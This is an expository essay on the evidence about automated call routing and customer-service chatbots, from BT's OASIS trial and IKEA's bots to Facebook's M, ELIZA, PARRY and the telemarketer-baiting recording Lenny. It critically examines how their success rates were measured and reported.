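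Earlier research on call routing had given encouraging results. Working from perfect transcripts, the router in Chu-Carroll and Carpenter's *Vector-Based Natural Language Call Routing* sent 10.2% of a bank's recorded calls to a person and routed 93.8% of the rest correctly. Accuracy fell by about four points with a real speech recogniser. But *A Portability Study on Natural Language Call Steering* (Kuo and Lee, 2001) moved a router of this type from a bank to recordings of BT's operator line, where it got about 40% of requests wrong, even with perfect transcripts. One cause was that the program ignored a list of common words that hadn't helped to tell banking requests apart, including every word of "hi can i have the time please". Retraining cut the errors to about 22% on transcripts and 34% on recognised speech.

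*OASIS Natural Language Call Steering Trial* (Durston, Farrell and colleagues, 2001) describes a live trial of a system trained on over 7,000 recorded requests in 25 classes. The system took 725 calls to BT's Leicester operator centre over two days in October 2000. Callers waited in the usual queue for about 15 seconds, then heard "Hello! this is the automatic operator. How can I help you?" Those who stayed silent or only said hello heard a second greeting. During this opening, 9% of callers hung up, and another 4% went to an operator without making a usable request.

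The system acted at once on requests it classified with high confidence, asked for confirmation when its confidence was low, and passed rejected requests to an operator. The speech recogniser got about half of the words right. The system classified 53.9% of first requests correctly, including those it correctly identified as belonging to no class.

Durston and colleagues published the share of callers who took each path, so readers can multiply the percentages to follow 100 callers from their first request to the end of the trial call.

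| What the system did with the first request | Callers | Right service | Wrong service | Operator | Hung up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right class, acted at once | 5.3 | 5.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right class, asked first | 35.5 | 20.9 | 0 | 12.4 | 2.1 |
| Wrong class, asked first | 27.9 | 6.1 | 2.0 | 16.5 | 3.3 |
| Wrong class, acted at once | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Rejected the request | 30.6 | 0 | 0 | 30.6 | 0 |
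| All | 100 | 32.4 | 2.7 | 59.5 | 5.5 |

Of every 100 callers who stay past the greeting, about 32 reach the right service without an operator, about 3 reach the wrong one, 60 speak to an operator, and 5 or 6 hang up. When callers lost during the greeting are included, 28 in 100 reach the right service, 2 reach the wrong one, 56 speak to an operator, and 14 hang up. Some sums differ slightly because of rounding.

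### What the confirmation question bought

Durston and colleagues emphasise that only 0.7% of callers went to the wrong service with no chance to object. Another 2% went to the wrong service after a confirmation question, mostly because they said yes without listening or misunderstood the prompt. In total, about 2.7% of callers were misrouted, nearly four times the 0.7% figure.

Even a 2.7% rate of wrong transfers is low for a classifier that got almost half of the requests wrong. If BT had not asked callers to confirm, and had acted on every classification the system accepted, 41 callers in 100 would have reached the right service and 29 the wrong one. With the confirmation question, 32 reached the right service and 3 the wrong one. The question therefore prevented 26 wrong transfers but also 8 or 9 correct ones. The extra work fell mainly on the operators, who took about 29 more callers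 in every 100.

The system had asked many of those 29 about the correct service. When it proposed the correct service, only 59% of callers confirmed it successfully. Another 35% went to an operator because the designers had programmed the system to treat any unclear answer as a no. This rule made wrong transfers rare, but it also sent callers to an operator when the system had already identified the right service.

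BT's system had high confidence in only 6 of every 100 requests and was correct on 88% of those, compared with 56% of the 63 in which it had lower confidence. BT could have asked fewer questions by lowering the confidence it required, but the additional callers who avoided questions would have come from the second group.

In 13 cases out of 100, the request belonged to no class and the system correctly rejected it. Those callers needed an operator, so even perfect speech recognition couldn't have automated more than 87. After the trial, the team improved the recogniser from about 50% of words correct to about 58%. They predicted that almost half of all callers might then reach the right place automatically, but they don't report a second live trial.

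The 0.7% rate also comes from a small sample. In about 630 of the 725 calls, the caller got as far as making a request, and 0.7% of those is four or five people, so the true rate could easily be anywhere between 0.2% and 1.6%. The finding that confirmation greatly reduces wrong transfers is much more secure, since it depends on hundreds of calls.

### Open questions against keypad menus

The Leicester trial had no comparison group, so it can't show whether callers would have done better with a keypad menu. Suhm, Bers and colleagues made that comparison on a real line in *A comparative study of speech in the call center* (2002). According to a summary by Human Factors International, a usability consultancy, they sent a random subset of callers to a system that asked them to describe briefly why they were calling, while the rest used the usual keypad menu. Because callers were assigned at random,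 the two groups should have been similar, and any large difference in results should come from the prompt.

Suhm, a speech scientist at the research company BBN, reports in Speech Technology's *Lessons Learned from Deploying Natural Language Call Routing* that the open question helped with as few as eight destinations. Suhm says research on open prompts has also found fewer routing errors, less time in the menu, and callers who were more willing to cooperate and more satisfied.

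Suhm gives the example of customers who want to disconnect a phone they can no longer afford. When given a menu, some choose "moving" and others choose "other", whether they press keys or speak.

BBN sold a router of this kind, Call Director, which Natarajan, Prasad and colleagues (2002) describe in *Speech-enabled natural language call routing*, so Suhm had a commercial interest in open questions. But Suhm also writes in the article that open questions cost more than spoken menus because of licence fees and specialist work, and generally recommends them only to centres with millions of calls a year and several distinct destinations.

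Open questions also did not remove the need for menus altogether. Callers often said something as vague as "I have a question about my bill", so the system had to ask a second question. One router with more than 40 call reasons classified each of the ten most common correctly at least half the time, but its accuracy on rare ones could be very low. Adding a rare request to the list may therefore gain a company almost nothing.

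### Following the call to the end

BBN's researchers thought the automation rate was the wrong measure for a routing system, whose main job is to get callers to the right employee. Their alternative was to follow a sample of calls from the first prompt to the end of the conversation with the employee, since that conversation shows whether the call went to the right place.

Departmental statistics miss some of these errors because they don't include callers who went wrong before reaching an agent. A caller's words can also mislead. Suhm gives the example of someone who reports that a high-speed internet connection doesn't work. The cause may be a faulty installation, an incomplete activation or an overdue account, and these need different staff, so a router can classify the sentence correctly and still send the caller to the wrong person.

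BBN measured the benefit in agent seconds saved per call. A patent by Peterson and Suhm (2005), *Apparatus and method for quantifying an automation benefit of an automated response*, describes how to calculate this from the sequence of events in each call and the time an agent would have needed for the tasks the system performed. This measure counts partial automation. If a caller keys in an account number and then speaks to an agent, the automation rate doesn't change, but the agent saves the time of asking for the number.

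Suppose a phone company has two possible menus. A call normally takes an agent 200 seconds, or 20 seconds less if the caller has keyed in an account number. With menu A, 30 of every 100 callers never reach an agent, because 20 get what they want from the menu and 10 give up. With menu B, 25 of every 100 never reach an agent, and all 25 get what they want. On both menus, every caller who reaches an agent has keyed in an account number.

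| | Menu A | Menu B |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that end without an agent | 30 | 25 |
| Tasks completed without an agent | 20 | 25 |
| Agent seconds saved by completed tasks | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Agent seconds saved by account numbers | 1,400 | 1,500 |
| Agent seconds saved per call | 54 | 65 |

A manager who looks only at the automation rate would choose A, even though B saves more staff time and helps more customers.

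The same method gives a different view of the OASIS trial. Suhm estimates that a misrouted call wastes one to three minutes, because the first agent has to diagnose the problem and the caller has to wait again and repeat it. The savings below are for 100 callers who made a request, assuming that staff lose all of that time and that each correct transfer saves an operator 15 seconds.

| Time lost on each wrong transfer | With BT's confirmation question | With no confirmation |
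|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 330 seconds saved | 1,100 seconds lost |
| 2 minutes | 170 seconds saved | 2,800 seconds lost |
| 3 minutes | 10 seconds saved | 4,500 seconds lost |

Without the question, 69 callers in 100 would have bypassed the operator, compared with about 41 with it. However, the version without the question uses more staff time than it saves under every assumption in the table. The version with the question barely breaks even if a wrong transfer wastes three minutes. The calculation leaves out requests that the system fulfilled completely, each of which would have saved more than 15 seconds, and the extra time that callers spent talking to the machine.

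### Why people call

BBN also recommended measuring how often customers called for each reason. The count had to cover every call the automated system received, because counting only the calls that agents answered would leave out anyone who finished or gave up before reaching an agent. These frequencies limit what automation can achieve. If 4% of callers want to change their address, even a perfect address-change service can help at most 4% of them all.

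In 2001 one of BBN's clients built a speech application that let callers order telephone directories. BBN followed calls from beginning to end and found that fewer than 1% were about directories and only 0.1% reached the new application, because the menu in front of it was so complicated. A test of the application alone could have missed this problem, since the application might have worked perfectly for every caller who reached it.

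An open question at the start of the call might have brought more people to the directory service, but Suhm advised against using one for this purpose, since even a perfect router could only have raised the share of callers reaching it from 0.1% to under 1%. Account balances and payments were far more common reasons for calling, and customers could deal with them without an agent. BBN recommended making those two services easy to reach.

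### After the caller hangs up

Following a call to its end doesn't show what the customer does next. In the Leicester trial, about 14% of callers hung up, and Durston and colleagues don't report whether these callers rang again, went to a competitor or gave up. Someone who hung up and rang back within the two days could have been counted as a second caller, and perhaps as a success.

The trials were also short, and people may speak differently to a machine once they're used to it. Kuo and Lee note that experienced callers learn which phrases work, while people who call an operator usually do so only once and may not realise they're talking to a machine. A bank's customers, who ring every month, could therefore do better after a year than in a two-week trial. The system could also get worse if its language model weren't updated. *Stochastic language adaptation over time and state in natural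 spoken dialog systems* (2000), a study of 30,000 transactions with the AT&T system, found that the language people used for the same task changed over time.

None of these trials measured repeat contact, which Stoianov and colleagues later tracked for the bank's bot. A caller who asked AT&T for credit for a wrong number would not have known whether it had arrived until the next bill came, and the third trial lasted two weeks, so it could have ended before then.

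## What companies recorded about web and messaging bots

BT's engineers published where callers ended up on every path through the Leicester trial. Companies that put bots on websites and in messaging apps rarely gave that much detail. They put single figures in press releases or passed them to reporters, and other outlets repeated them with small changes. How far to trust a figure depends mainly on its original source, which could be a retailer describing its own bot, a supplier selling bots or an unnamed insider.

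### IKEA's Anna

IKEA launched Anna, its website assistant, in March 2005, and it covered more than 120,000 products, according to Rousselet's *The rise of the machines*. VentureBeat reports that customers could ask about prices, parts, store hours and meatballs. In 2007 the speech company Loquendo gave Anna a voice on the British site. Loquendo's announcement described the result as "truly human-like", according to Viscusi's *Loquendo TTS Helps Bring 'Ask Anna' to Life for IKEA Website* (2007).

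Rousselet writes that some early customers insulted Anna. Magnus Jern, president of the mobile company DMI, helped launch Anna's mobile version. He told the BBC's *Would you want to talk to a machine?* that the team had at first tried to impersonate a person, that this invited stupid questions, and that "around 50% of questions were sex-related".

This figure is a contractor's recollection, with no time period or total number of questions given. It also counts questions rather than people. If 90 visitors each asked one question about furniture and 10 visitors each asked nine rude questions for fun, half of the 180 questions would be rude, even though nine in ten visitors wanted help with their shopping.

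Nobody outside IKEA knows why it closed Anna. IKEA told the BBC in 2016 that it had removed Anna the year before, after more than ten years, because times had changed and technology had developed. It gave no figures and mentioned no complaints. The BBC added that customer frustration "may have played a part". In *Chatbots*, Brandtzæg and Følstad (2018) cited the BBC article but wrote that frustrating conversations may have played a major role, dated the closure to 2016 and credited the remark about sex-related questions to IKEA itself. VentureBeat went further and presented the BBC reporter's guess as the company's stated reason, writing that IKEA had cited customer dissatisfaction.

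### IKEA's Billie and the 47%

Ingka Group, the largest IKEA retailer, introduced a new bot called Billie in the financial year that ended in August 2021. According to its press release *AI and Remote Selling bring IKEA design expertise to the many* (2023), whose figures later articles repeat, Billie "resolved approximately 47% of customer enquiries it received" from 2021 to 2023, which came to 3.2 million interactions and saved nearly €13 million. If 3.2 million is 47%, Billie received about 6.8 million enquiries and left about 3.6 million unresolved.

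Ingka doesn't define "resolved". Insight DIY published a copy of the release that has "handled" in the same place, which is a much weaker claim.

Other outlets described the 47% as a share of a different total from the one Ingka used. One was The Star, in *IKEA bets on remote interior design as AI changes sales strategy* (2023), a Reuters story from two weeks before the release. The later retellings are Futuriom's *Enterprise AI Profile* (2026), PYMNTS's *IKEA Turned 8,500 Call Agents Into Design Consultants*, and CIO.com's *How IKEA turned a €13 million chatbot into a €1.3 billion business* (2026).

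| Account | What the 47% is a share of | Enquiries Billie dealt with |
|---|---|---|
| Ingka Group | enquiries that Billie received | 3.2 million |
| The Star | customers' queries to call centres | not given |
| Futuriom | all inbound calls ("nearly half") | not given |
| PYMNTS | all inbound enquiries | 3.2 million |
| *How IKEA turned a €13 million chatbot into a €1.3 billion business* | the 3.2 million interactions | about 1.5 million |

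A bot's resolution rate depends on which enquiries are counted, because many customers never use the bot. If, for example, customers contacted Ingka 20 million times in those two years, including by phone and e-mail, then Billie resolved 47% of the enquiries it received but only 16% of the total.

PYMNTS also reports that IKEA "looked at the other 53%", found that these customers wanted help designing rooms, and retrained 8,500 call-centre employees to provide it. Ingka's release mentions the retraining but no such analysis. According to The Star, the retraining began in 2021, the year Billie launched, so it can't have started as a response to two years of unresolved enquiries.

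Billie took over a small part of the work of the 8,500 employees Ingka moved into sales, and Ingka moved them for other reasons as well. Ingka's figure of 3.2 million interactions over two years comes to about 376 per employee, or fewer than one per working day. The savings over the same period come to about €1,500 per employee, a small fraction of anyone's wages. These figures rule out CIO.com's description of the 8,500 as people whose work machines were mostly doing.

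The savings figure works out to about €4 per resolved interaction. Ingka presumably assumed that each of these customers would otherwise have contacted an employee. If half of them would have found the delivery date on the website instead, the saving is half as large. Ingka didn't state in the release whether it subtracted the cost of running Billie.

The €1.3 billion in the CIO.com headline is Ingka's figure for all sales through its remote customer meeting points in the year to August 2022. The State of AI, which checked the story against its sources, found that people were still repeating the figure as current three years after the release. CX Today, citing Fortune magazine, puts these sales at €1.25 billion in the latest financial year and €1.08 billion the year before, and reports growth of 15% to 20% a year over three years. These figures are inconsistent with steady growth from €1.3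 billion, so either sales fell sharply after 2022 or Ingka now counts them differently. Either way, there is no evidence that the bot produced the sales.

### The Messenger bots and the "70% failure rate"

When Facebook opened Messenger to bots in April 2016, the first developers had only two weeks to build theirs. David Marcus, the head of Messenger, acknowledged this in September of that year and conceded that the early bots weren't good enough to replace ordinary apps, according to Engadget's *Facebook Messenger chief admits bot launch was 'overhyped'* (2016). The number of bots still grew quickly, from 11,000 when the BBC counted them in 2016 to more than 200,000 in late 2017, according to MarTech's *On Facebook's Messenger, people and businesses trade 2B messages a month*. These totals don't measure how many customers benefited from the bots.

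Some retailers were already leaving Messenger. The clothing company Everlane, one of its first partners, had used it to send customers notifications but went back to e-mail in early 2017. Digiday's *Drop it like it's bot* reported that customers of Spring, a shopping service, found its bot hard to use and less personal than they had expected. Weinberg's *Bots and Humans Strain to Get Along on Messenger, Twitter* describes how 1-800-Flowers customers often got replies in the same thread from both an employee and a bot that could take an order in a few taps.

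In February 2017 several outlets reported that Facebook's bots had a failure rate of 70%. The figure was based on an article in The Information about changes to Messenger, whose reporter wrote that both the business bots and M, Facebook's own assistant, had trouble fulfilling requests without human help. Dice's *Bots* quotes the article as saying that bots could fulfil about 30% of requests during testing. Naked Security's *Facebook or Google* (2017) quotes another report of the same finding, which specifies that these requests were fulfilled "without human agents". Other outlets subtracted 30 from 100 and called the remaining 70% failures.

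Secondhand accounts disagree about which bots the 70% failure rate covers. MediaPost's *Facebook Chatbots Hit 70% Failure Rate* applies it to the bots "in aggregate", and notes that Facebook had not responded to its questions in time. Digiday attributes the announcement to Facebook. None of the accounts gives the number of requests, the companies involved or the test for counting a request as fulfilled. A failure rate for a few pilot bots might not hold for the tens of thousands then on Messenger.

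The 70% failure rate reported for Facebook's bots also includes every request that an employee completed. A customer who asked a bot for a refund, reached a clerk and got the money would count as a failure. The BBC article on Anna says that Luvo, a bot the Royal Bank of Scotland was testing among its staff, could solve problems without human help "about 30% of the time", and presents this as a strength. Calculated the same way as Facebook's, Luvo's failure rate was also 70%, and Billie's was 53%.

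Facebook responded by relying less on free text. In March 2017 it added a permanent menu to Messenger bots and let businesses turn off typing, according to The Register's *Confirmed* (2017). Syd Lawrence, whose company The Bot Platform sold tools for building such bots, told The Register that people preferred pressing buttons to typing, and that one customer's bot did almost 10,000 per cent better than its mobile website at a common task. That could mean that 1 website visitor in 1,000 completed the task, compared with about 1 bot user in 10. But people who open a shop's bot have usually decided to buy something, while many website visitors are only looking, so a bot can get a figure like this without being better than the website.

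### Facebook's M

M had no fixed list of subjects. The Information reports that users asked it for cinema tickets and for piñatas for birthday parties. BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Is Shutting Down M, Its AI Concierge* also lists restaurant bookings, plane tickets, drawings and an argument with a cable company, and says M once sent parrots to a rival news organisation.

The software drafted an answer to each request, and a contractor either sent the draft or replaced it with a better one. Either choice gave the software an example to learn from. Contractors did this round the clock for more than two years. Facebook's researchers first estimated that M would need tens of thousands of requests before it could book a restaurant without people. According to The Information's unnamed source, the estimate later rose to many millions.

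The Register's *Facebook gives its 007s license to kill M* (2018) puts the trial at about 2,000 users. If each made one request a day and a tenth of the requests were for restaurants, M would have collected 50,000 restaurant requests in about eight months, but 5 million would have taken about 68 years. Facebook could have collected them faster by admitting more users, but it would have needed more contractors to answer their requests, and restaurant bookings were only one of M's tasks.

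In April 2017 Facebook released a different version of M to all its American users. Opus Research (2017) notes that it no longer used people. It watched conversations and offered a short list of actions, such as sharing a location when a friend asked "Where are you?" or calling a cab. Facebook kept these suggestions when it closed the original M on 19 January 2018.

Press reports said that M never passed 30% automation, and The Information reported about the same share for bots in testing. Neither figure is attributed to Facebook. A Facebook spokesperson declined to tell The Register why M was closing, how many people had worked on it or what it had cost. The company said only that it had wanted to learn what people needed from an assistant and had "learned a lot".

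### How a worse bot gets a better figure

Most of these figures are automation rates or something close to them. Customers who give up can raise the rate, as in the earlier example of menus A and B. Those who then come back can raise it even more, because each attempt counts as a new contact.

Suppose two shops are each contacted by 100 customers, and each shop's bot can solve the problems of 60 of them. The first bot hands the other 40 to an employee at once. The second keeps repeating the same steps until those 40 close the chat, and they return the next day and insist on talking to a person.

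| | Hands over at once | Lets customers give up first |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 100 | 100 |
| Contacts | 100 | 140 |
| Contacts that end without an employee | 60 | 100 |
| Automation rate | 60% | 71% |
| Problems the bot solved | 60 | 60 |

The second bot solves no more problems and wastes a day for 40 people, but its owner can publish the higher figure. Tracking repeat contacts, as the bank in Stoianov and colleagues' paper did, would expose the difference. Messenger's standard reports couldn't track them. Facebook (2016) said its free tool counted messages sent, messages received and people who blocked the bot. Businesses had to log transfers to employees themselves if they wanted to count them.

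A bot's reported success rate can also change with the mix of requests, even if the bot stays the same. CX Today reports that Billie could assist 47% of the customers using it in its first two years, a figure that has since risen to 74%. Billie may have improved a great deal, but a bot that hadn't improved could show the same rise. Suppose a bot resolves 90% of questions about order status and 20% of all others. If 39% of its questions are about order status, it resolves 47% overall. If that share rises to 77%, it resolves 74%. A shop could raise the share by moving the chat button from its home page to its order-tracking page.

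A randomly chosen comparison group, like the keypad callers in Suhm and colleagues' study, would separate these effects, but the IKEA and Messenger figures don't include one. Without a comparison group, the bot also gets credit for problems that would have gone away anyway. If a customer asks about a late parcel, gets a tracking link and receives the parcel the next morning, the chat looks like a success, even though the parcel would have arrived without the chat.

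Companies also choose which figures to release. Ingka published Billie's results while promoting its remote sales, and IKEA gave no results for Anna when it explained the closure. Unnamed people supplied what is known about M's shortcomings. Telenor's 80% figure came from its supplier, Nuance. An average of the published rates would mostly cover bots that companies wanted to publicize, along with a few whose staff talked to reporters.

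### What bots kept and what they gave up

Companies' decisions are better evidence than the percentages they publish, because decisions cost money and sometimes contradict the company's publicity. Facebook promoted Messenger bots as something to talk to, but within a year it let businesses disable typed messages to their bots. It also hoped to offer its assistant M to everyone, but kept only M's suggestions.

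Companies left similar kinds of requests to bots. Anna gave prices and opening hours. CIO.com reported that Billie handled routine questions about product availability, delivery times and order status. Domino's customers could order a pizza through Messenger, and Taco Bell's bot took group orders in the office messaging app Slack. In each case, the company already had the answer in a database or could list the choices in advance, and the customer knew roughly what to ask for.

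Joe Corr of the advertising agency CP+B told Digiday that bots built around a "structured request", like Domino's, were easy, and that the trouble started when bots tried to be conversational. Corr thought a fluent opening made things worse, because customers then wrote more casually and the bot stopped understanding them. These are impressions from people in advertising, and the article's praise for the Taco Bell bot comes from the head of the team that built it. But Corr's view is consistent with what Facebook did, even though Facebook had strong reason to prefer the opposite conclusion.

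Brandtzæg and Følstad, who study how people use technology at the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, reached a similar view. They blamed the failures partly on companies rushing to be first and choosing poor uses for their bots, and partly on customers phrasing requests in more ways than designers had foreseen. Giving customers fixed answers to choose from avoids misunderstandings, they wrote, but brings back the old style of interface with limited choices. A customer may reasonably wonder what a bot that is mostly buttons adds to a web page, but ordering a pizza through one in an app that is already open saves a visit to the website.

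Requests went to people when the customer didn't yet know what they wanted or when the answer depended on judgement. According to Ingka's release, chatbots in general help design whole rooms without human intervention, but Ingka trained thousands of employees to do that work. Zillman (2026), reporting for Fortune from Ingka's sales centre in Helsingborg, describes a customer who rang to order a kitchen worktop in the shape of an irregular hexagon, with a stove in the middle. The sales representative had to ask colleagues whether IKEA could make it.

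The split between requests that bots kept and requests that went to people doesn't show that the bots served customers well on the ones they kept. A bot that answers badly but costs little can stay on a website for years, especially if its owner measures closed chats. The split also depended on what was worth automating, not just what was possible, so some of the requests that went to people were probably easy but too rare to justify a script.

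## Whether people took the bots for human

A bot can succeed in three ways: people may take it for a person, feel that it understands them even though they know it's a program, or get what they came for, such as a refund or a delivery date. A cash machine does its job although nobody takes it for a person or feels understood by it. A bot can also pass for a sympathetic person without doing anything useful. Loquendo called IKEA's Anna "truly human-like", but resembling a person doesn't help a customer whose shelf is missing its screws.

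Most of the evidence on whether people took bots for human comes from three programs that never served customers. ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist, PARRY imitated a paranoid patient, and Lenny imitates an old man on the telephone. All three are scripted bots, because people wrote their replies or reply patterns in advance.

### A therapist who needn't know anything

Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT wrote ELIZA as a platform for research into human-machine conversation, according to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), a history of the program. In *ELIZA* (1966), he explained the method by imagining a foreigner who hears "I am very unhappy these days" and understands only "I am", but can still ask "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" ELIZA likewise split the sentence around the words it recognised and attached a stock phrase to the rest. If a phone company used this rule, a customer who typed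 "I am very unhappy about this charge" would be asked "How long have you been very unhappy about this charge?"

Weizenbaum had his program play a therapist because a therapist can ask basic questions without seeming ignorant. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist knows what a boat is and has some reason for asking. Weizenbaum stressed that the patient makes this assumption whether or not it's true. The program therefore needed almost no stored knowledge of the world.

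Weizenbaum (1967) reports in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* that people new to ELIZA were told to imagine a problem they might take to a psychiatrist, to pretend they were talking to one, and never to leave that role. When they left it, ELIZA's replies quickly got worse.

In ELIZA's best-known conversation, a woman talks about her boyfriend, her depression and her father. Many readers find the exchange smooth, but they supply the connections themselves, because ELIZA based every reply except the last on only the sentence just before it. Weizenbaum thought people also found ways to make sense of odd replies, sometimes even crediting the other speaker with hidden depth, until there were too many contradictions to explain away and their impression of that speaker collapsed.

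There is very little evidence that ELIZA passed for a person. Bilofsky's *ELIZA* (1981), the manual for a home-computer version, reprints the 1966 paper in which Weizenbaum says that some subjects were "very hard to convince" that the program wasn't human. He doesn't say how many subjects there were or what they knew beforehand, and he asks what experimental design would make the test more rigorous. The manual makes a stronger claim, that the program was famous for making people think they were talking to a person. It also recommends the program for showing off a computer to friends, who would presumably have known they were typing to a machine.

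The evidence that ELIZA seemed to understand people is a little better, though it is also anecdotal. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew it was not a person, but after typing a few sentences to it, she asked him to leave the room. According to Jurafsky and Martin, when Weizenbaum suggested storing all the conversations for analysis, people objected that this would invade their privacy. Eliza Archaeology's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) quotes a later passage in which he wrote that he was startled by how quickly and deeply people became emotionally involved.

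Weizenbaum didn't think ELIZA understood anything. He thought a listener showed understanding by drawing valid conclusions from what it heard, not by keeping a conversation going. ELIZA discarded almost everything people typed, so if a man said he was unmarried and later mentioned his wife, it couldn't detect the inconsistency. Weizenbaum wanted a future version to infer that the man might be widowed or divorced.

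Weizenbaum also saw that ELIZA worked by hiding its misunderstandings, and that a useful program would have to reveal them. The 1967 paper describes a new script, for arithmetic, that did so. When a user told it that a ball had a radius of 10 and asked for the area, it asked whether to treat the ball as a circle. The user said no. It then asked about a sphere, the user said yes, and it gave the right answer, about 1,257. When the user typed a German sentence that fitted none of its patterns, it replied that it hadn't understood. Automated telephone lines relied on the same kinds of confirmation and fallback thirty years later. The new script was much worse at conversation than the therapist script. Weizenbaum wrote that the therapist script could perhaps have coped with a remark about the call of the sea, while the arithmetic script would have replied that it didn't understand.

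### PARRY's judges

PARRY, which Kenneth Colby and colleagues at Stanford described in 1971, played a paranoid patient, a role that excused even more odd replies. The program classified each of the interviewer's sentences as hostile, friendly or neutral, and raised or lowered three numbers that stood for fear, anger and mistrust. It then picked a reply from lists of prewritten sentences. If an interviewer typed "You belong in a hospital", the program treated this as an attempt at control and raised its anger score. If it recognised nothing, it asked what the interviewer meant, carried on with the subject or changed it, as a paranoid patient might.

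In *A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation* (1971), Colby, Hilf and colleagues had eight psychiatrists interview a hospitalised paranoid patient and a version of PARRY by teletype, a typewriter linked to a computer. None of the psychiatrists knew that one "patient" might be a program. They rated each for paranoia from 0 to 9, and another 33 psychiatrists rated the transcripts. Of the 41, 20 gave the real patient the higher final rating, 15 gave it to PARRY and 6 rated them equally.

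The psychiatrists' recorded comments show how they made sense of replies that didn't fit. One asked PARRY "How do you mean?", got the answer "Shouldn't I be?", and remarked that the question hadn't worked very well. Later, the same psychiatrist asked whether the patient was trying to avoid the underworld, and PARRY answered that no one had any power over gangsters. The psychiatrist noticed this didn't follow and suggested the patient might have become too defensive to answer directly.

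This generosity didn't always help the program. Its poor grasp of English often made its replies irrelevant, and three clinicians who interviewed early versions attributed this to brain damage instead of the condition Colby wanted them to diagnose.

None of this tested whether experts could pick out the machine if they knew there was one. That is close to the test the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and has to say which is which. In *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews*, Colby and Hilf (1972) instead mailed 100 psychiatrists and 100 computer scientists a pair of finished transcripts, one with a patient and one with PARRY, and asked which was the computer.

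In *Multidimensional Analysis in Evaluating a Simulation of Paranoid Thought Processes*, Colby and Hilf (1973) added a control. They made a version of PARRY that chose from the same sentences at random, regardless of what the interviewer typed, and sent transcripts to another 200 psychiatrists.

| Judges who replied | Program in the transcript | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 psychiatrists | PARRY | 21 | 20 |
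| 67 computer scientists | PARRY | 32 | 35 |
| 69 psychiatrists | random version of PARRY | 34 | 35 |

The judges of PARRY did no better than chance. In total, 53 of 108 were right, which makes it unlikely that much more than 60% of such experts could have identified the patient. But judges did just as badly with a random program that ignored every question. Since the test couldn't distinguish a working program from a random one, its results reveal very little about how well either of them converses. Colby and Hilf drew the same conclusion and called the question of which is the machine too coarse to be useful.

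Detailed ratings were more informative. Psychiatrists rated PARRY about 1.5 points higher than they rated the patients for failing to understand language, and also higher for bizarreness and disordered thought. PARRY's scores for failing to understand weren't significantly different from the random version's, although the random version did worse on the other two measures. So the psychiatrists could see that PARRY followed the conversation badly, even though judges couldn't tell from the transcripts which interview was with a machine.

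The design favoured the program in other ways. The judges couldn't ask their own questions, and Colby and Hilf admitted that PARRY would fail if experts in both psychiatry and computing conducted the interviews. PARRY also had to match a very unusual human. In the published transcript, the real patient says that the Hell's Angels have a contract out for his death, while PARRY complains about crooked gambling at a racetrack. A judge who assumed the stranger of the two was the program would have been wrong. Colby and colleagues had also found in informal trials that ordinary judges couldn't tell a program with limited English from a person who joked or ignored the usual rules of conversation.

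### Lenny and the telemarketers

Unlike PARRY, which looked for patterns in the interviewer's sentences, Lenny doesn't process words at all. According to VICE's *The Story of Lenny, the Internet’s Favorite Telemarketing Troll*, an anonymous IT worker created it in 2009 to answer telemarketing calls at the company where he worked. It plays recordings of a lonely, hard-of-hearing old man who is proud of his family and at one point has to go and quieten some ducks. People can transfer unwanted calls to a server that runs the bot.

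According to *Using chatbots against voice spam* (Sahin, Relieu and Francillon, 2017), the program plays 16 recordings in a fixed order. It waits until the caller has been silent for 1.55 seconds before playing the next one. If the caller says nothing for seven seconds, it plays "Hello?" After the sixteenth recording, it goes back to the fifth and repeats from there for as long as the caller stays on the line.

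The first five recordings fit the way sales calls usually begin. In the first, Lenny gives his name, and in the second he has trouble hearing. The third is a plain "yes", the fourth a more enthusiastic one, and the fifth asks about something that happened earlier. One caller, Brianna, asked for the person responsible for the electricity bill. When Lenny said he couldn't hear her, she repeated the question. He answered "yes", so she began her pitch. Another caller was checking a name and took the same "yes" as confirmation.

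These calls work because the caller does most of the organising. Telemarketers follow detailed scripts full of questions that invite a yes, which lets them continue to the next line. They also want a sale, so they have a reason to repair any gap. A puzzling answer takes a few seconds to deal with, but hanging up means starting again with a stranger. Relieu, Sahin and Francillon (2019) studied the moment when Lenny can't hear, and found that callers kept the call moving forward while they dealt with the problem. When callers repeated themselves, they often shortened what they had said. A caller named Michelle, for instance, dropped her "how are you" when she repeated her introduction.

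When callers can't repair a misunderstanding, they can put it down to Lenny's old age. The hesitations and restarts in his recordings, along with the pitch of his voice, suggest that he is old. In seven of the 200 calls that Sahin and colleagues studied, callers decided that he had dementia or tried to reach his nurse. Relieu argues in *How Lenny the bot convinces you that he is a person* that the long, rambling stories also help by building a character callers can relate to.

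In the 200 calls, callers stayed for an average of 10 minutes and 13 seconds and heard 27 of Lenny's turns, or 1.7 times the whole script. Only 11 callers, about 5%, said they were talking to a recording or a machine.

The 5% figure probably understates how many callers realised that Lenny was a recording, because it includes only those who said so. Others may have realised and hung up without saying anything. Five callers noticed the repetition and said that something was wrong with Lenny, and four asked whether he was playing a prank. Callers who stayed on the line weren't necessarily fooled, since two who had recognised the recording remarked that they were still getting paid for the call.

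The sample also came from a collection of successful calls. Sahin and colleagues drew most of their 200 calls at random from 487 recordings that the server's operator had chosen to publish on YouTube, and they added some unusual cases, such as an hour-long call. They also obtained the server's log of 19,402 calls over 18 months, 78% of which ended within two minutes. The 4,094 longer calls lasted an average of 5.6 minutes, a little over half the average in the published sample. The operator, who goes by Mango, told VICE that only 1% to 2% of calls last more than ten minutes. If that was true of the logged calls, 190 to 390 of them lasted that long, or roughly 5% to 9% of those that got past two minutes.

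Many of the short calls, though, aren't evidence of whether Lenny is convincing. Some failed because of problems with call forwarding, and in others a telemarketer's dialling machine called when no employee was free to speak. The full log therefore makes Lenny look less convincing than it is, although the published recordings exaggerate its success. The fairest estimate is that a caller who really started talking to Lenny typically stayed for several minutes.

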